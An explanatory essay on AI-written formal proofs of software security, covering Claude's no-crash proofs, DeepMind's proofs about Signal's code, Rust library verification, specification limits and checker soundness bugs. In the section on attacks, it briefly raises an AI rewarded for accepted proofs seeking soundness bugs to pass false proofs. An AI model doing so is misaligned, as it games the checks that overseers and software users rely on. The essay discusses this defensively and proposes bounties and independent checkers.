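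DARPA has also backed the opposite approach, in which AI finds flaws and patches them one by one. In its AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems that looked for vulnerabilities, wrote fixes and judged whether security alerts were genuine, with minimal human help. Georgia Tech reports that the seven finalists had 143 hours to analyse 53 software projects. Team Atlanta, which included researchers from Georgia Tech and Samsung, won the $4 million first prize in August 2025, according to The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025).

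These systems have a big practical advantage: they work on existing code without a full specification, because a crash or a memory error is a fault in almost any program. They had 143 hours for 53 projects, an average of under three hours each. But if they find no bugs, that doesn't show the code has none. Defenders who can't wait for proofs should still use such tools, and for most existing software, proofs will not be available soon enough for some time.

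### Getting fixes into use

AI can already find flaws in large numbers. In December 2026, Chapman reported in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* that AI testing had exposed more than 1,300 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. Finding a flaw helps only after somebody has reviewed a fix, released it and installed it on each machine.

Verified software goes through the same steps, and replacing a whole component is a bigger change than applying a patch, so AI-written proofs may not make society safer quickly. The operators who most need help are often the least able to make such a change. Axios notes that water systems, rural hospitals and local governments often lack the time, money and staff to improve their defences. Many of them also run old code on machines they can't easily switch off.

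DARPA had the same difficulty with its contest. It and ARPA-H, the American government's health research agency, added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrated their tools into software relevant to critical infrastructure.

But slow updates are also an argument for proof. If an SSH server has ten serious flaws over a decade, its operators have to install ten urgent updates, each after a period in which attackers may already know about the flaw. One planned installation of a verified server could replace most of those updates. The server would still need updating when the protocol changes or somebody finds a gap in the specification, but there should be far fewer emergencies.

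ARIA's approach to old systems is to leave them unchanged and put verified components around them. For example, a water company with a twenty-year-old pump controller that nobody dares to update could place a verified gateway between the controller and the internet. The gateway would discard every message that didn't come from an authorised device. The controller would keep its flaws, but an outsider could no longer reach them directly. This is much more practical than replacing the controller, and one gateway design could protect many kinds of equipment.

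The gateway protects less than a verified controller would. An attacker who takes over an engineer's laptop can send messages that the gateway will accept because they come from an approved sender, including one that triggers an old flaw in the controller. To stop that, the gateway would have to check the content of each message as well as its sender, and someone would have to specify which commands are safe for that particular pump.

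ARIA has also tied its funding to adoption. Ammann turns away applicants with no plausible route to deployment, and ARIA introduces the funded teams to infrastructure operators who can comment on specifications and perhaps become users. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs. They own the software they write, but if they take no steps to deploy it within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can make them release it as open source or hand the commercial rights to somebody else. These terms can prevent teams from shelving good components, but they don't require infrastructure operators, such as water companies, to install them.

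## The large AI-written proofs of late 2026 and their limits

When davidad dropped ARIA's machine-learning grant in autumn 2025, he was betting that general-purpose models would soon learn to write proofs without it. The evidence at the time was mixed. A benchmark from that September, the source of Tegmark's vericoding figures, contains 12,504 specifications. Models solved 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the reasoning to an automatic solver called z3, whereas in Lean the model has to supply more of it. This probably explains most of the gap between Lean and the other two.

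These problems were small and came with specifications. On larger proofs, models needed supervision. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early trial in which the coding agent Claude Code completed many complex proof steps by itself but needed an expert "project manager" to guide it.

A year after the benchmark, the models needed much less help. In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude had written in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Finding the intermediate statements is most of the work in a proof like seL4's, but for Fermat's Last Theorem Claude could draw on a proof that mathematicians published in the 1990s. Ordinary code, such as an image decoder, is a better test of whether AI can find the intermediate statements itself,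 because nobody has published an argument for why an image decoder never crashes.

### Proofs about 123 open-source libraries

That test came in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. All are included in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that "fuzzes" open-source software by running it on huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. The libraries therefore already had entry points for testing, which are short functions that pass a string of bytes to the code under test.

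Claude turned these tests into proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and all inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them.

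Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, which is good evidence that the proofs achieve something the tests did not. A failed proof often points to the bug. For example, if a prover tries to show that an index always stays inside a buffer but cannot prove one case, that case may describe an input that breaks the program.

Claude fixed bugs as well as finding them, and AI-written fixes have a poor record. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two models from earlier in 2026 on patching six serious vulnerabilities. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths through the code, and sometimes changed what the program did. A no-crash proof would expose an incomplete fix, because it covers every path from the entry point. But it wouldn't expose a change in behaviour, so a patch that made an image library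 reject every image would pass.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports a length about 900 times that of the original seL4 proof. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the length at a billion lines of Rocq. Nobody will read proofs this long or needs to, as long as the proof checker is sound, but people do need to know what the proofs assume.

Claude's proofs are about compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct, but the programs were compiled for RISC-V and the proofs use a model of that processor and of Linux. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, and most phones use Arm. These need different binaries (the files of machine instructions that compilers produce), and the same C code can be safe on one processor and unsafe on another. For example, a program might use an input byte to look up an entry in a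 256-entry table. On RISC-V, C compilers normally treat a plain `char` as a number from 0 to 255, so every lookup lands in the table. On x86, they normally treat it as a number from −128 to 127, so a byte of 200 becomes −56 and the program reads memory before the start of the table. The x86 version would have this flaw even if the RISC-V version had been proved safe.

Engineers can close this gap. In October the security company Zellic published a proof about a complete x86 Linux program, including the C standard library it uses. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes the proof is the first of its kind and notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V. The project still combined AI models with expert human guidance.

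A more lasting limit is that "does not crash" is a weak property. A library can accept an expired security certificate without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for, so no-crash proofs would miss most of them too. Anthropic's researchers tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. Attackers can presumably use simple methods too, so they could still find many logic bugs in a library proven never to crash.

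### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Google DeepMind set out to prove much more about much less code. Its target was libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe a system that works in four steps:

1. An AI agent writes a specification in Lean under human guidance, and people approve it.
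2. A formal description of the AArch64 architecture defines what each machine instruction does. An addition instruction, for instance, puts the sum of two registers, modulo 2^64, into a third. This lets the system reason about the compiled program directly.
3. A team of AI agents searches for proofs without human help.
4. A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's checker verifies it against the approved specification. An agent therefore gains nothing by proving an easier statement instead.

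The proofs cover the two main parts of a Signal conversation. In the first, a handshake called PQXDH, two devices agree on secret keys. In the second, called the Triple Ratchet, they keep replacing those keys as the conversation goes on. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved four properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** an outsider cannot learn the keys on which the devices agree.
- **Authentication:** each device is really talking to the one it thinks it is.
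- **Forward secrecy:** an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation becomes secret again once the devices have exchanged fresh keys.

Cryptographers usually prove such properties only about a protocol's design. These are the first proofs that connect a protocol's guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. They would catch many logic bugs that a no-crash proof would miss. For example, if libsignal reused an old key by mistake, the program would still run without crashing, but the proof of forward secrecy could fail.

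*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that DeepMind tested whether the system could detect real bugs by putting two that developers had already fixed back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This is more informative than a failure to prove it secure, which could mean only that the agents gave up too early. The proofs also show that the specification was strict enough to exclude those two bugs. But two is a small sample, and DeepMind knew what the bugs were when it chose them.

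Schock also reports that the work took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the code. Even if all nine people who signed the technical report had worked on it full-time, the total would be about 0.7 person-years, compared with at least 22 for seL4. That is a very large drop in human labour, even though the comparison favours AlphaProof Code by leaving out the computing and the time spent building the system, and the two projects proved different things.

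The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, a ratio of 250 to one. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives "over three million" lines of proof, which would make the ratio about 115 to one. The trusted lines matter more than the proof lines because they contain the specifications and the description of AArch64, and if one of them is wrong, Lean will accept a proof of the wrong thing.

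A few experts can read 26,000 lines, but that is a lot to get exactly right, and it is nearly three times the length of seL4 itself. The parts that describe a processor are easier to trust than the rest because engineers can test them by running the same instructions on real chips. Later projects can also reuse them. Specifications of what Signal should keep secret can't be tested against hardware, and each new program will need its own.

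According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), DeepMind verified a small compiled harness that uses libsignal for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the Signal app itself. The harness does not cover group chats or the rest of the phone, so an attacker who takes over the operating system can still read messages off the screen without attacking the protocol.

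### Proving one property many times

Proofs can sometimes be produced cheaply without a language model. In November 2024 the Rust Foundation and Amazon Web Services began paying people to verify Rust's standard library. Safe Rust relies on this library, which contains unsafe code, and Lean (2026) attributes about two thirds of vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem to such code. The library has roughly 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks.

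For the first year contributors worked almost entirely by hand, writing 725 harnesses for Kani, a tool that checks a function on all inputs within certain limits, and more than 50 proofs in another tool. Progress then stalled. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes the tool that followed, Autoharness, which goes through the library and calls each eligible function with symbolic inputs (inputs that stand for any value the function could receive). It produced 16,748 harnesses, and Kani verified 11,970 of them, equal to about 35% of the library's functions.

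Autoharness could do this because it checks every function for the same few faults, such as reading outside a buffer or using uninitialised memory, so nobody has to specify what each function is for. Claude's no-crash proofs don't need that specification either, but they follow the input through a whole program, which is much harder than checking functions one at a time.

### What old software is supposed to do

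Proving more than the absence of crashes requires working out what the software should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this is now the bottleneck. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had an AI model formalise one of Anthropic's software kits in Lean and received 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. The bugs were real, but the exercise didn't show that the code was correct, because a proof about a formal model of the code can be valid even if that model omits something the code does. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification and would benefit if specifications stayed difficult, but their logic is right.

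*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay for philanthropists, calls it "foolish" to pay a few start-ups to have AI generate verified replacements for popular open-source software. The requirements for such software are scattered across decades of emails, bug reports and social media posts that the AI has never seen, and the people who run the software may not know them either.

Suppose an old program that reads invoices accepts dates in a format the standard forbids, because one large supplier has always sent them that way. No document mentions this exception. An AI that writes a specification for a replacement from the standard will produce a verified program that rejects the supplier's invoices. If the AI copies the old program's behaviour instead, it may carry over flaws such as accepting expired certificates.

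The computer scientist Adam Chlipala replied in the comments that this won't matter much in the long term, because he would replace whole systems instead of single components. His example is the software that controls one process in a nuclear power plant. The engineers who supplied its requirements are no longer available, and reconstructing those requirements would be risky. But AI could eventually redesign the entire plant from the simpler specification that it produce electricity safely.

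He argues in part that end-to-end proofs catch mistakes in the specifications of internal components. For example, a sort that returns an empty list can meet the faulty sorting specification. Suppose a phone book sorts its entries and then searches them, and the only requirement specified for the phone book is that anyone who looks up a name gets the number stored for it. The proof can't be completed, because a sort that is allowed to discard entries could lose the name. The engineers have to fix the sorting specification to finish the proof, and users never need to trust that specification.

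This is a good argument for proving large systems as a whole, but it is of little use for the next few years because nobody will rebuild the world's power plants before attackers get better AI. Rebuilding them "safely" would also take a great deal of specification work, and the new systems would still have to exchange data with old ones that other people own.

Another commenter suggested proving properties that are easy to state, such as that no program in a sandbox can write to any file outside it. Specifying everything Linux does may be impossible, but engineers could look for a small set of changes to Linux that makes this one property provable. The details of Linux would matter only inside the proof, so nobody would have to specify them separately.

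The commenter concedes that this specification is useless on its own, since a sandbox that refuses to run anything would satisfy it. That is less of a problem for existing software than for new software, because users of a patched Linux will quickly notice if their programs stop working. A bigger problem is that a program unable to write to outside files might still send stolen data over the network.

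The two large projects mostly support the sandbox reply. Both began with existing code and proved properties that somebody could state without working out everything the code was for. Claude's proofs used the condition that the fuzz tests already checked. DeepMind's specification was harder to write, but forward secrecy and the other properties are standard in cryptography, and Signal's protocol design is public. Few programs have such clear security goals.

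Signal also supports part of Chlipala's case. The proofs run from machine instructions up to the protocol's guarantees, so a wrong statement about some function in between should make a proof fail. Neither project tested his larger proposal to redesign whole systems. Neither tried the wholesale replacement that *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* warns against, so they give no evidence against that warning. An AI can prove that an old library never crashes without knowing what the library is for, but it would need to know that to replace the library safely.

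### Attacks on what the proofs assume

A footnote in the same essay describes a failed attempt in January to hack several targets with frontier models. A later search of five popular verification tools, using an AI model for cybersecurity, found confirmed soundness bugs in z3, Rocq, Kani and Verus, but none in ACL2, an older proof system.

Several of the results above depend on these tools. Kani checked the Rust library, Dafny and Verus normally rely on z3, and Keles describes Claude's proofs as written in Rocq. A soundness bug affects only proofs that use it, and a proof will rarely do so by accident. The danger is that an AI rewarded for accepted proofs, or a criminal, will look for such a bug. Suppose a hospital buys software that comes with a proof and runs the checker before installing it. A supplier who knows of a soundness bug could sell the hospital a program with a back door and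 a "proof" that there is none.

The case for using untrusted AI provers depends on the checker being correct, so these bugs matter more than ordinary ones. The essay proposes paying bounties for them and listing them in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. It also recommends work on checkers that check each other, such as lean4lean, a second checker for Lean proofs. If two teams write their checkers independently, a false proof has to exploit a bug in each to pass both. Running a second checker takes little extra computation, because checking a proof is quick. It won't catch a mistake in the specification or in the description of the processor, because both checkers would take these as given.

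Proofs about encrypted communication also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Chaudhuri and colleagues give two kinds of proof for Signal. A symbolic proof assumes that nobody can break the encryption without the key. A computational proof is more realistic because it models the attacker as an algorithm with limited time and shows that breaking the protocol would require solving a hard problem.

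A typical computational proof shows how to turn any attacker who succeeds with probability ε into a method that solves the hard problem with probability at least ε/q, where q might be the number of conversations. If no practical method solves the problem with probability greater than δ, then ε ≤ qδ. With q = 2^30 and δ = 2^−100, the attacker succeeds with probability at most 2^−70, which is negligible. If somebody discovers a fast method that always solves the problem, δ becomes 1 and the limit on ε rises to 2^30, which rules out nothing because no probability is greater than 1. The theorem is still true and the proof checker will still accept it, but it no longer gives any assurance of security.

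On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so even a perfect verification of an affected algorithm's implementation would not protect against them. The announcement named no algorithm, so it gives no reason to think that Signal or any other particular product is affected. The companies don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

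Both companies support a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, and plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Anyone whose verified software uses an affected algorithm will have to replace it and prove the changed parts again. Doing those proofs by hand could take so long that operators would have to choose between keeping their software verified and switching to a safe algorithm. If AI can redo the proofs in weeks, operators can switch and still have verified software.
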